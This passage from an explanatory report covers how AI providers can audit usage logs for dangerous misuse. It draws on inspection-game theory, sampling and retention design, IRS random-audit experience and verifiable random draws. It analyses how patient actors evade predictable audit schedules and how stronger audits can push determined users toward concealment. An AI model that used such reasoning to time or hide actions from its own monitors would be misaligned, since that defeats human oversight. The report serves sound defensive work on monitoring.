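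Real cases that the auditor already knows about can serve the same purpose. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found all four known cybersecurity incidents again. This is reassuring, but a search with a sensitivity of only 47% would also find all four one time in twenty. Anthropic's staff also knew what those incidents looked like before they began the wider search. Known cases are also likely to be easier to find than unknown ones, because somebody has already found them.

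Planted cases may be too easy for a similar reason. People who write harmful conversations for a test usually make the harm clear so that the right answer is certain. They may also work from the same description of harm that the reviewer uses. Axios reports that a US nuclear security agency developed indicators of worrying conversations, and that Anthropic used synthetic prompts based on this work to both train and test the nuclear classifier. The 94.8% detection rate therefore mainly measures how well the classifier learned those indicators. Someone with a real nuclear project might ask about something the indicators don't cover, or mention the project only briefly during hours of ordinary work.

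It is hard to invent realistic context for a planted record. A project in Anthropic's fellows programme examined automated audits, in which one AI model makes up situations to test another. When the researchers gave the auditing model real instructions, tool definitions and code from deployed systems, its scenarios won 32.8% of comparisons for realism, up from 4.6%. An AI reviewer might therefore pick out a planted record because the details look artificial, without understanding the harm.

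The auditor can make planted cases harder to detect by starting from real harmless records, with suitable privacy protection, and having a separate team add the harmful activity. The team should include cases of varying subtlety and some harmless look-alikes. Reviewers should see exactly what they would see in the real audit, because a full log may contain information missing from an agent's final report. *Hacking or Just Failing?* tests its monitors first with only the task and the agent's report, then with the complete log as well.

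Planting cases also changes how people work. If one real session in a million is harmful, planting even one case per thousand sessions makes harm look a thousand times more common than it is. Human reviewers who see a case every day or two will probably stay more alert than those who never see one, so the sensitivity measured during a short test might not last after the test ends. This is a good reason to keep planting cases throughout the audit.

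An audit looks stronger than it is when the reviewer's sensitivity is measured only on easy cases. Suppose an auditor assumes there are ten harmful sessions and uses the nuclear classifier's sensitivity of 94.8%. Sampling 27% of all sessions then appears to give a 95% chance of catching at least one. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of real cases, that chance is about 83%. With a single harmful session, even reading every record would give only a 60% chance. It is safer to measure sensitivity separately for obvious and subtle cases and to plan with the lower figure.

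## Scheduling audits when actors can adapt to them

The detection probabilities so far apply when the auditor samples from every day. Suppose instead that a provider reads sessions only from the first week of each quarter, and the schedule is public. Someone who waits until the second week faces a detection probability of zero, regardless of the sample size or the reviewer's skill. The audit may still catch people who don't know the dates or are in a hurry. But it can't catch a patient actor who knows the schedule, and that is probably who most worries an auditor looking for weapons work. Health inspectors visit restaurants unannounced for the same reason. Makofske (2018) explains in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* that firms might otherwise comply only when they think an inspection is likely.

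Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s as "inspection games". *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) defines an inspection game as a model in which an inspector checks that another party, the inspectee, obeys the rules. The inspector wants to deter violations and, failing that, to detect them with the highest possible probability and as soon as possible. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from quality control, where faults happen by accident.

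### One violation and one hidden inspection

In the simplest game, the inspector makes one inspection in n periods, and the violator acts in one of them without knowing which the inspector has chosen. The inspector's best plan is to give every period the same chance of inspection, because a violator who knew the inspector's habits would choose a period with a lower chance. The inspector then catches the violation with probability 1/n, which is 8.3% for one inspection in twelve months. With m hidden inspections the chance is m/n, so three in twelve months give 25%.

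### When the violator can see past inspections

Inspections are often visible to the people being inspected. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) analyses an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as seismic events under a nuclear test ban. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) describes Dresher's game as one in which the violator can count the inspector's visits and commits at most one violation. The violator gets +1 for an undetected violation, −1 for a caught one and 0 for no violation. The inspector's payoffs are the negatives of these.

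The case of two periods and one inspection can be solved by hand. Let p be the chance that the inspector inspects in the first period. A violator who acts in the first period gets −1 with probability p and +1 otherwise, or 1 − 2p on average. A violator who waits learns whether the inspector has used the inspection. If so, the violator can safely act in the second period and gets +1. If not, the inspector will inspect in the second period, so the violator complies and gets 0. Waiting therefore yields p on average.

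The inspector minimizes the better of these two options by making them equal. Setting 1 − 2p = p gives p = 1/3, and the violator's average payoff, called the value of the game, is also 1/3. If the inspection were hidden, the inspector could choose each period with equal probability and hold the violator to an average of zero.

For m inspections in n periods, the value to the violator is:

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

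C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m periods out of n. For twelve months the values are:

| Inspections in 12 months | Violator's average payoff if inspections are visible | If they are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.01 | 0 |

A violator who can see inspections has an advantage because the inspector's budget can run out. The inspector can remove this advantage by replacing the fixed budget with an independent 25% chance of inspecting each month, which averages three inspections a year. Past inspections then give no information about future ones, and a violation in any month has an expected value of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50, the same as against three hidden inspections.

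Independent decisions make the workload uneven. In about 3% of years there would be no inspections, and in about 5% there would be six or more. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) notes that it is hard to have employees do something at random times without a lot of idle time. *Statistical Constraints* (2014) treats this as a scheduling problem in which five inspectors must visit each site every five days on average. It rejects any schedule whose gaps between visits fail a statistical test for the pattern that random timing would produce. The aim is a "memoryless" plan, in which the chance of an inspection doesn't depend on how many there have been.

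Von Stengel extends Dresher's game to several violations, each with its own reward. The violator keeps the rewards from successful violations, and the game ends when the inspector catches one. With three visible inspections in twelve months and a reward of 1 for each violation, the game's value to the violator rises from 0.55 when one violation is possible to 1.23 when up to three are. If the violator needs three successes and only the third pays, as when someone steals material for a bomb in stages, the value falls to 0.28.

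The inspector's best schedule is the same however many violations the other side intends. In the twelve-month example, the inspector should inspect in the first month with a probability of about 22%. This matters in practice because an inspector doesn't know how many violations have gone unnoticed. Von Stengel proves that the result holds only if the penalty for a caught violation is proportional to the reward at stake.

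### Announcing a random policy

The games so far have been zero-sum, meaning that the inspector loses what the violator gains. But most inspectors would rather have no violation than catch one, since even a caught violation means that deterrence has failed. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) accounts for this preference and lets the inspector announce a random policy in advance. The inspectee can't openly threaten to break the rules, because it has already promised to obey them. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this approach inspector leadership and finds that it applies naturally to inspections.

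A binding announcement can reduce violations in the two-period game. Suppose a caught violation is half as bad for the inspector as an undetected one. The inspector then inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, with or without an announcement. Without one, the inspectee violates in one of the two periods 78% of the time. If the inspector commits to the 1/3 probability beforehand, the inspectee obeys in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspection has already been used, so the chance of a violation falls to 33%.

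The announcement works because it binds the inspector. Otherwise, an inspector who expected the inspectee to obey in the first period would rather save the inspection for the second, and the inspectee would anticipate this and violate in the first. A binding promise to inspect with probability 1/3, or very slightly more to break the tie, makes an early violation unattractive. In this model, an inspector who keeps the promise never catches anyone, so a lack of catches is a poor reason to stop inspecting.

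A fixed number of inspections deters violations only while some remain. With three inspections in twelve months, von Stengel's optimal policy has a 55% chance of using the last one before the final month, and the inspectee then violates without risk of inspection. He suggests that a treaty could instead specify an overall frequency of inspection, with a public randomising device.

At a constant inspection rate f, a violation doesn't pay if the expected penalty is at least as large as the expected gain:

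f × penalty ≥ (1 − f) × gain

To deter a violation, the penalty has to be at least as large as the gain when the audit rate is 50%, and at least 99 times as large when the rate is 1%. Solan and Zhao (2017), in *Optimal Dynamic Inspection*, study an inspector who can check only one of two agents in each period. If the penalty is large enough, choosing between them at random deters both. A provider with one review team and several products could likewise pick one product at random to audit each week, although with five products the penalty would have to be at least four times the gain.

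### Detecting a violation early

Damage often grows the longer a violation continues. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, give the example of a plant that pollutes a river. The inspector makes one secret inspection during a fixed period, and a perfect inspection at the end finds anything still undetected. The loss is the time between the violation and its detection.

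Suppose the period is a 90-day quarter. If the date of the interim inspection were known, the best choice would be day 45, and a violator could go undetected for 45 days by starting at the beginning of the quarter or just after the inspection. Keeping the date secret lets the inspector reduce this to 33 days on average, or 1/e of the quarter. The best plan favours later dates but never goes beyond day 57, because an interim inspection after that would be too close to the final one to shorten the delay much.

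Inspection errors lengthen the delay. If the secret inspection misses a violation 20% of the time, the average delay rises to about 40 days. A 10% chance of a false alarm adds less than a day. A false alarm helps the violator, who then knows that the only interim inspection is over and can act at once.

Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, consider an inspector who announces a testing procedure and may raise false alarms. If the timing of detection doesn't affect either side's payoff, the inspector can wait until the end and use all the evidence. If the inspector gains from early detection and the violator from late detection, comparing procedures requires only the average time to an alarm when the inspectee obeys the rules and the average time when the inspectee doesn't.

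An AI auditor can calculate how often a reviewer will raise false alarms and how soon, on average, it will catch an actor who keeps producing harmful sessions. Suppose a provider has 10,000 sessions a day, nearly all harmless, and reviews a random 1% of them. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate raises about one false alarm a day and catches the actor at the 125th harmful session on average. A reviewer with a higher threshold for flagging sessions might have 60% sensitivity and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It would raise a false alarm about every ten days but catch the actor at the 167th harmful session on average. Fewer false alarms may be worth the later detection for routine fraud but not for an attack on a hospital.

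### When regular inspections work better than random ones

Random timing isn't always best. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle (2023) model an employer who wants to keep an employee working on a project with as few costly inspections as possible. The employer fires the employee if an inspection reveals shirking. The project can also end in a breakthrough, which the employee's work makes more likely, or a breakdown, which it helps prevent.

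Ball and Knoepfle find that regular inspections are best if work mainly produces breakthroughs, as in a start-up. If work mainly prevents breakdowns, as in guarding a nuclear plant, and inspections reveal all past shirking, the employer should inspect at random, with the same chance at every moment.

The reason is that an inspection threatens a shirker only if the project lasts until the inspection. A guard who shirks makes a breakdown more likely, so an inspection in the distant future is a weak threat. Random timing makes some inspections earlier and others later, and for the guard, the earlier ones add more deterrence than the later ones lose. A researcher who shirks, by contrast, delays the breakthrough, so the project is more likely to still be running on a fixed inspection date.

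In Ball and Knoepfle's numerical example where work prevents breakdowns, random inspections cost 24% less than the best regular schedule. If shirking doesn't affect how long the project lasts, the two methods cost the same.

Regular inspections can deter shirking well only because shirking leaves lasting evidence. In the basic model, an inspection on a known date reveals everything the employee has done since the last one, so the employee can't safely shirk at any point before it. If the evidence is less reliable, a second inspection soon after the first adds little, and the best plan may be a fixed period without inspections followed by randomly timed ones. Ball and Knoepfle find that random inspections are best if the evidence fades quickly once the employee returns to work. They compare working just before a expected inspection to students cramming before an exam.

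An AI auditor can therefore read records on known dates, as long as the records from every other day are still there. The model also applies to a provider's own staff. Keeping safeguards switched on prevents breakdowns, so random checks would probably suit that work. The biological-weapons classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for eleven months, and random checks might have found this sooner.

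### Drawing records as they are created

The simplest way to apply this theory is to decide at random, as each record is created, whether to audit it. If the system selects each record independently with probability f, then k harmful records all escape audit with probability (1 − f)^k. This probability doesn't depend on when the records are created, so no day or month is safer for an actor than another. One record's selection also gives no information about the next, and there is no fixed quota of audits that could run out.

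Compare this with reading a recent window. Suppose traffic is steady and a provider can afford to read 1% of the sessions in a 13-week quarter. It could draw 1% of all sessions as they are created, or spend the same effort on 13% of the sessions from a single week. If there are 40 harmful sessions and the reviewer makes no errors, the detection probabilities are:

| When the 40 harmful sessions occur | 1% of all sessions | 13% of the last week, known to everyone | 13% of one week, chosen secretly at random |
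|---|---|---|---|
| All in the last week | 33% | 99.6% | 7.7% |
| All in one earlier week | 33% | 0% | 7.7% |
| Spread evenly over the quarter | 33% | 34% | 34% |

A secret audit window works better than a known one against someone who can wait, but sampling from every week is more than four times as effective against a burst of activity. The known window can look effective in a test because it does very well when the harmful work happens to fall inside it, but the auditor can't count on an adaptive actor to choose that week.

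The sampling rate has to stay constant as traffic changes. If staff read a fixed 1,000 sessions a day, the rate is 2% on a day with 50,000 sessions and 0.5% on a day with 200,000. Someone who knows this can act on the busiest days, when the rate is lowest. It is better to sample the same percentage every day and let sampled sessions wait a few days to be read. The total to read is fairly predictable, because a 1% sample of a million sessions will nearly always contain between 9,700 and 10,300.

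*Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* recommends automatic random selection for security checks. This is easier with AI records than with visitors at a gate, because reviewers can read the selected records later, during normal working hours. The selection can also be hidden from users, which removes the advantage that the violator in Dresher's model gets from counting inspections.

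### Sampling the past

An inspector in Dresher's game can never go back and check a period that was not inspected, but an auditor of AI use can if the provider has stored its logs. If a provider keeps every session from the quarter, an auditor can announce the audit date months ahead, on that day draw a random 1% of the quarter's sessions, and have the same 33% chance of detecting at least one of the 40 harmful ones. Old logs also let an auditor look for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of at the time, as when Anthropic found a January incident in August.

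Short retention periods limit what an audit can detect. If the provider deletes sessions after 30 days, an audit at the end of a 91-day quarter can draw only from the last 30 days. It has no chance of detecting dangerous use in the first 61 days, two thirds of the quarter.

| Audit schedule with 30-day retention | Chance that an audit can still draw a given session |
|---|---|
| Once a quarter on a known date | 100% for the last 30 days, 0% for the first 61 |
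| At random, once every 91 days on average | 28% for every session |
| At random, once every 10 days on average | 95% for every session |
| Regularly, every 30 days | 100% for every session |

Random dates make a quarterly audit harder to avoid, but regular monthly audits cover the whole year with 12 audits, while randomly timed audits need about 36 to cover 95% of it. Regular timing works better here because the evidence lasts for a known length of time. However, a 30-day schedule leaves no room for delay. If one audit starts three days late, three days of records are lost, so an auditor would be wise to leave a margin.

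Selecting sessions for audit when they are created avoids the problem if the provider copies them to a separate store before the originals expire. Keeping a sample of, say, 1% for longer is also easier to defend on privacy grounds than keeping every session. The provider would still need permission to keep the sample, and once the originals expired, it could search only the sample for anything it later learned to look for.

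### When detection comes after the harm

An audit of old logs may detect a project only after it is finished. Avenhaus and Krieger quote a 1972 IAEA document in which the purpose of nuclear inspections is deterrence "by the risk of early detection". Some of their models measure the time until detection. Others set a critical time and count any later detection as a failure, which seems to describe work towards a weapon better.

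The chance of detecting a project overstates the chance of stopping it, because some detections come too late. At a sampling rate of 7.2%, an auditor has a 95% chance of drawing at least one of a project's 40 sessions. The chance of drawing at least one of the first 20 is 78%, and of the first ten, 53%. If the actor completes one session a day and reviewers read each sampled session ten days later, only the first 30 sessions can lead to detection before the project ends, so the chance of detecting it in time is 89%.

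Reading sessions only once a quarter is much worse. In one case from Anthropic's threat-intelligence report, attackers used a stolen key for about three weeks. If a three-week episode begins at a random time, there is a 23% chance that a quarterly audit date falls within it. Otherwise the attackers finish before anyone reads a session, even if the logs are complete.

Audits can't prevent some harms, even if the auditor reads each record immediately. If a single answer contains the missing step for a weapon, the user has it as soon as the model responds, so only a safeguard that blocks the answer can prevent this. An auditor who finds the record later can still identify the account, warn the authorities and show that the safeguard failed. Those are good reasons to sample old records, but the auditor shouldn't count such findings as prevention.

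### Whether to publish the sampling rate

The theory of leadership favours publishing the audit rate, because an audit can't deter people who don't know about it. Tax authorities have much of the evidence on how strongly people respond. Publishing the rate also makes it harder for the provider to cut the audit quietly after a few years in which it finds no dangerous use.

Auditing 1% of sessions at random can deter a long project because the chance of being audited grows with each session. A project of forty sessions has a 33% chance of at least one being audited. If the reviewer recognises the dangerous use, a penalty about twice the gain is enough to make the expected loss exceed the expected gain. For a project of four sessions, the chance is only 3.9%, and the penalty has to be more than 24 times the gain. Someone who risks only losing a free account may not be deterred at either length.

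Publishing a very low audit rate could weaken deterrence if people had assumed the rate was higher. At 0.02%, the lowest rate in Anthropic's monitoring of internal use, someone who runs 40 sessions has a 0.8% chance of having at least one sampled. Keeping the rate secret might deter misuse better for a while, but only until someone leaks it or works it out. Raising the rate gives a provider in this position more lasting protection.

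Setting a separate audit rate for each product also creates a problem, because an actor who can choose between products will look for the one with the lowest rate. A reasonable compromise is to publish a minimum rate that applies to every record and keep any additional sampling secret. The provider can then check one product more often for a month without announcing it, and nobody can infer that another product goes unchecked.

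The provider should always keep the individual draws and the random key that determines them secret. Outsiders then can't see whether it is auditing as promised. Von Stengel describes a committed inspector who uses a roulette wheel or another device with a verifiable probability. An AI provider could give the key to an independent auditor, who would repeat the draw and check that every selected record had reached a reviewer.

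## What tax authorities learned from random and targeted audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has run random and targeted audits side by side for decades, which provides good evidence on what random audits miss and how people respond to the risk of an audit. Most IRS audits are targeted, or "operational": the agency picks returns whose filers look likely to owe more tax. The National Research Program (NRP) instead audits a random sample to measure how accurately people report. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), a study of how the IRS selects returns, used 71,900 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and 791,900 operational audits from 2014 alone, about 55 times the average number of random audits per year.

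### Risk scores with a random core

The IRS scores returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax owed by a significant amount, and a high score raises the chance of an operational audit. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency fits this score to the results of random audits, not operational ones. If the score were fitted to the audits it had helped select, it would be based on very little data about low-scoring returns. If people then began to cheat in a way that didn't raise their scores, few operational audits would examine their returns, and the mistake would hardly show in the data.

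The scores also go out of date. Before the NRP, the last random study covered returns for 1988. Bennett's *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study* reports that the IRS tried three times in the 1990s to run another, but could not win support from Congress and others, who thought the audits too burdensome. By 2003 the old data were leading the IRS to conduct a large and growing number of enforcement audits of people who had complied, according to GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003). The first NRP study examined 46,007 returns for 2001, and from January 2006 the IRS used the results to update its scores, which until then had relied on taxpayers' behaviour from 1988. AI models and their uses change much faster than tax returns do, so a provider would need to sample at random continuously.

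An AI provider can copy this arrangement for common violations, but probably not for the most serious ones. Bennett estimates that 39.8% of taxpayers underreported what they owed for 2001. At that rate, 46,000 random audits give the IRS about 18,000 examples to learn from. If one AI session in a million is harmful, a random sample of 46,000 sessions will contain no harmful ones about 95% of the time. The provider can still use that sample to see which harmless sessions get high scores, but it has to use known or invented cases to train the score to detect weapons work.

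Henderson and colleagues tested whether a single sample could both find unpaid tax and measure it. They used NRP audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the whole population. Choosing only the returns with the highest predicted adjustments recovered plenty of tax but gave a badly biased estimate of the total owed. Replacing a small share of these returns with randomly chosen ones removed much of the bias but did not guarantee an unbiased estimate.

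Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, does have that guarantee. It groups returns by predicted risk and samples the riskier groups more heavily, but gives every return some chance of selection. To form the estimate, it divides each result by that return's chance of selection. An auditor who samples some kinds of AI traffic more heavily than others needs the same correction. Shifting more of the sample to risky returns finds more unpaid tax but makes the estimate less precise, because a few results from the thinly sampled groups then have a large effect on it.

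### A shrinking sample

The NRP sample is stratified. The IRS sorts returns into groups by features such as reported income, self-employment and claims for certain tax credits, and draws at random within each group. It samples high earners more heavily, so about 11% of the people in the sample from 2006 to 2013 came from the top 1% by reported income.

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) gives the sample sizes since 2006:

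| Tax year | Returns in the random program | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | About 46,000 | First NRP study |
| 2006 | 12,800 | Smaller yearly samples, combined over three years |
| 2007 to 2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year | No major change in size |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Limited to returns needed for estimating improper payments |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year | New sample design |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half chosen by the old method, half with AI |
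| 2020 | 1,500 | AI-assisted random sample only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | 1,500 random, 2,500 aimed at higher risk |

The IRS attributes the large cut in 2016 to declining resources. Its redesign is meant to get more out of fewer audits. An AI model predicts how likely each return is to be wrong and by how much. The agency then groups returns, partly by how much they might reveal about new or unfamiliar kinds of misreporting, and draws 1,500 at random from these groups. Every return has some chance of selection. The agency chooses another 2,500 from the returns most likely to produce a large tax change. Only the 1,500 randomly drawn returns can represent the whole population as the old sample did.

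Some groups have become much harder to measure. The old samples included more than 2,500 returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which goes to people on low incomes, while the new ones include fewer than 500. For a simple random sample, that drop would more than double the margin of error. The IRS is exploring ways to fill such gaps with operational audits, but it doesn't choose those at random, so it would have to correct for selection bias.

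GAO criticised the IRS for dropping the old method after 2019 before evaluating the new one. By August 2025, according to the list of recommendations attached to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS had documented how its selection models work and when to update them. It had also written most of a plan for evaluating the new sample, but had paused work on a process for validating the models because of competing priorities.

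### Examiners miss about half

The IRS estimates that individuals underreported their income tax by $278 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. What examiners found in random audits accounts for only $145 billion of that. The IRS added the other $133 billion to adjust for what it thinks they missed. If the adjustment is right, the examiners' sensitivity, measured in dollars, was about 52%. For the income of sole proprietors, who run unincorporated businesses alone, it was about 43%.

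The adjustment comes from a method called detection controlled estimation, which compares examiners who audit similar returns. Suppose three reviewers of AI sessions each read equally large random samples and flag 100, 80 and 60 sessions as violations. The method assumes that the best reviewer misses nothing, so it attributes the others' lower counts to missed cases and estimates 300 violations in the three samples instead of 240. If all the flags are correct but the best reviewer misses half the violations, there are 600. If the best reviewer misses nothing but 20 of that reviewer's 100 flags are wrong, the estimate of 300 is too high.

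The IRS has some evidence that even its best examiners miss problems. In a pilot, specialists in very wealthy taxpayers and the usual NRP staff reviewed the same returns, all with more than $30 million of income, and generally identified different problems. Comparing the usual staff with one another would not reveal problems that none of them recognise.

Smaller samples make the method harder to use. It generally requires an examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income, and with 4,000 returns a year, many examiners may not reach that number. It would not work for very rare AI harms, because no reviewer would see enough true cases to compare. The officials in charge of the examiners were unfamiliar with the method, so no one was using its results to train staff. In July 2025 the IRS said it was developing a replacement and planned to use it in the estimates due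 in summer 2026.

An AI provider can check its reviewers more directly than the IRS can. The IRS told GAO that its adjustment is difficult to validate in the field because it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. An AI provider can give a stored session to a second reviewer, or to a specialist, without contacting the user again.

### What random audits failed to see at the top

*Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) looked for kinds of evasion that the random audits of the National Research Program (NRP) had missed. It pooled 105,167 NRP audits for 2006 to 2013 and compared them with operational audits, disclosures of foreign accounts and a separate random study of businesses. The NRP examiners found that people had failed to report about 4% of their true income overall, but only 0.6% among the top 0.01% of earners, who therefore appeared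 unusually honest.

The operational audits suggest that the very rich evade more tax than the random audits found. From 2007 to 2013, the IRS audited about 17% of the top 0.01% each year and recommended an average of $967 million a year in extra tax. Even if everyone else in that group had paid in full, this would be at least 1.2% of the tax the group owed. The random audits implied that less than 0.05% went unpaid. The random sample included so few very rich people that chance might explain the gap. But the 1.2% assumes that the other 83% evaded nothing, and Guyton and colleagues show that chance can't explain the gap under more realistic assumptions.

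Foreign accounts provided a more direct test. From 2008 the US government pursued foreign banks and offered reduced consequences to people who disclosed their accounts, and tens of thousands did. The NRP had already audited 187 of the people who first reported foreign accounts between 2009 and 2011. Examiners had noticed unreported foreign accounts in fewer than five of those cases, or about 2% at most.

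That figure is somewhat unfair to the examiners because they didn't specifically check foreign account reports in audits for years before 2009. After the checks began, they audited 41 people with US addresses who later disclosed accounts in tax havens, and still caught fewer than five. Anyone they caught would also have been unlikely to appear later as a first-time discloser, so the figures make the examiners look worse than they were. But nearly 7% of the top 0.01% appear on the researchers' lists of likely offshore evaders, far more than the random audits suggested.

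The program also missed evasion inside pass-through businesses, whose profits count as the owners' personal income. Examiners checked the owners' tax returns but seldom the businesses' own returns, and found that owners had failed to report 4.6% of this income. When the IRS randomly audited 4,515 businesses of one common type, S corporations, for 2003 and 2004, it found 19.5% unreported. An AI reviewer would have the same difficulty when an agent hands most of a session's work to other agents whose logs are stored elsewhere.

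Guyton and colleagues blame the procedures and information available to examiners, and stress that these are not necessarily limits of random auditing itself. The random study of S corporations supports them, because it found much more by examining a different record. More audits of the old kind would have made the estimate more precise without correcting its error.

The researchers then estimated how much the evasion that audits missed matters. Adding it raises total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but raises the top 1%'s share of that total from 11% to between 21% and 44%. The range is wide because it depends on assumptions about how much wealth was hidden and who owned it. An audit can evidently come fairly close on the total while being badly wrong about who is responsible, and the second error is more dangerous for an AI provider worried about a few capable actors.

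### When the risk of an audit deters

Economists usually explain the deterrent effect of tax audits with a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. A taxpayer decides how much income to declare, knowing that an audit is possible but not certain. Let t be the tax rate, f the chance of getting caught, and k what the taxpayer has to pay for each hidden dollar if caught, including the tax. Hiding a dollar saves t if nobody notices and costs k − t if somebody does. The expected gain is:

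(1 − f) × t − f × (k − t) = t − f × k

So hiding the first dollar is worthwhile if f × k is less than t. This is the same condition as in the inspection games, with t as the gain and k − t as the penalty. People who dislike risk will hide less than others, but the condition for hiding anything at all is the same.

At a tax rate of 25% and a 0.5% chance of getting caught, the IRS would have to charge $50 for every hidden dollar to cancel the expected gain from hiding it. Real penalties are far smaller, yet Americans pay about 85% of their taxes voluntarily and on time, partly because the chance of getting caught is much higher than the audit rate for most income. Employers report wages to the IRS and withhold tax from them, and software compares their reports with people's returns. According to GAO, taxpayers misreport about 1% of income that others report in such detail, and about 55% of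 income with little or no such reporting. An AI provider similarly holds a record of everything its users do, but this raises a harmful user's chance of getting caught only if a person or program reads the records and recognises the harm.

Audits also affect people whom the IRS never contacts. The overall audit rate fell from about 1% in 2008 to 0.5% in 2014, mainly because of budget cuts, but it fell by different amounts for different kinds of taxpayer. Plumley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) used this variation to study this effect in an IRS working paper, *The Comprehensive General Indirect Effect of Auditing Individual Income Tax Returns*. Using NRP results for 2006 to 2015, they compared the errors on each return with the audit rate that similar taxpayers had faced three years earlier, because news of audits typically takes that long to spread.

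| Part of the return | Change in misreporting per return if the audit rate rises by one percentage point |
|---|---|
| Wages and salaries | $36 less |
| Partnership and S corporation income, capital gains, alimony | $447 less |
| Sole proprietors' income, rents and other income with little outside reporting | $392 less |
| Deductions and other offsets to income | $95 more |
| Tax credits | $95 more |

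The increases in the last two rows suggest that some people responded by cheating on a different part of the return. Overall, Plumley and colleagues estimate that a dollar spent on audits brought in about $3 directly and another $5 to $20 from people who reported more honestly. They calculate that the fall in audit rates from 2009 to 2012 saved $211 million in audit costs but lost at least $1.8 billion in tax.

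Halving the audit rate from 1% to 0.5% would raise misreporting of sole proprietors' and similar income by only about $196 a return, less than a tenth of the average. The estimates also depend on the method. When the researchers used audit rates from two years earlier instead of three, the effect on this income disappeared and the indirect return fell to about $3. They couldn't fully separate the effect of audit rates from that of other changes over the period. And because they measured only the misreporting that examiners found, some of the apparent improvement could be evasion that had become harder to detect.

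Guyton and colleagues explain why that might happen by extending the Allingham-Sandmo model so that taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to make their evasion harder to detect. This is worthwhile only when the amount at stake is large enough. If audits can't detect concealed evasion, a higher audit rate makes concealment more attractive. An AI provider that doubles its sampling rate without making its reviewers better at detecting concealed misuse might therefore deter casual misuse but lead its most determined users to hide their misuse more carefully.

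### Actors who expect no penalty

Taxpayers are unusually easy to deter because the government knows who they are and can take their money, and most of them have to file again next year. Someone misusing AI through a stolen key or a disposable account may expect no penalty. If k − t is zero, hiding income is worthwhile at every audit rate below 100%, and so is misuse. The same is true for someone who values success more than anything a court could take away.

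Audits are even less of a deterrent to someone who needs to succeed only once. A person who cheats on taxes every year for 30 years, with a 0.5% chance of being caught each year, has about a 14% chance of being caught eventually. Someone who needs a single answer from a model takes that risk only once. A later penalty can still deter this person, but only if it is severe and likely enough to outweigh the benefit of having the answer. For the gravest harms, it is safer to assume that audits deter nobody and to judge audits by how often and how soon they detect dangerous use.

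The tax evidence probably applies better to identifiable people and companies with something to lose, such as a provider's own staff, its contractors and the businesses that build products on its models. Plumley and colleagues cite studies in which taxpayers became more compliant after the IRS visited or audited another client of the same tax preparer. Similarly, a company that resells access to a model might check its users more carefully after an audit of one of those users or of a competitor.

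### A draw that outsiders can check

In July 2022 the *New York Times* reported that the NRP had selected two former FBI leaders for its intensive audits, James Comey for his 2017 return and Andrew McCabe for his 2019 return. Both were prominent opponents of Donald Trump, who was president when the agency began the first audit. In *TIGTA Finds IRS Audit Selection Process Flawed but Not Politically Motivated* (2022), the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka remarks that the coincidence seemed a statistical anomaly at best.

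The odds can't settle whether the two men were selected by chance, because they depend heavily on the assumptions used. There were roughly 300 million returns for the two years together, and the NRP selected more than 10,900 of them, according to The Trusted Professional, an accountants' publication. If every return had the same chance, the probability of selecting these two men in these years was about one in 750 million. But the newspaper would presumably have been just as interested in other well-known opponents. If there were 100 of them, the chance of selecting at least two was about one in 38,000. If they were also ten times as likely as average to be selected, as high earners had been in earlier samples, it was about one in 400.

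Only a check of the selection process could answer the question. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration did this check and reported in late November that the selection had been random. Federal Times' *Tax audits of Comey, McCabe were random, inspector general says* (2022) quotes the finding that "the processes and computer programs worked as designed", which made it harder to single anyone out. The review took more than four months, and the public still had to trust the inspector general.

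An AI provider may face the same suspicion if a random audit happens to open the sessions of a journalist or a competitor. It may also be suspected of leaving out an important customer. It can prepare for both suspicions by making the draw reproducible. Before the audit period starts, the provider chooses a secret number and publishes a fingerprint of it, a short code that matches only that number but doesn't reveal it. A public lottery then supplies a second number. The provider combines the two numbers into a key, and a published program selects sessions using the key and each session's identifier.

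The provider can't steer this draw because it committed to its secret number before the lottery, and users can't predict the draw without that number. An independent auditor later receives the secret number, checks it against the fingerprint and repeats the draw on the full list of sessions. The session identifiers have to come from a system that nobody with the key can influence. If the chance of selection depends on a risk score, the auditor also needs the scores and the exact version of the model that produced them. The IRS would have struggled to support such a check in 2024, when GAO found that its finished documents lacked the detail an analyst would need to run the selection models independently.

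The auditor should also account for every record that was drawn but never read. GAO's approximate sample sizes for 2017 and 2019 add up to 12,000, about 1,100 more than the inspector general's figure. Rounding may explain some of the difference, and the IRS may have had good reasons to remove returns after the draw. But a fair draw gives little protection if staff can drop records unnoticed afterwards, so a provider should log each removal and the reason for it, and let the auditor inspect the log.

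## Combining automated screening with a random sample

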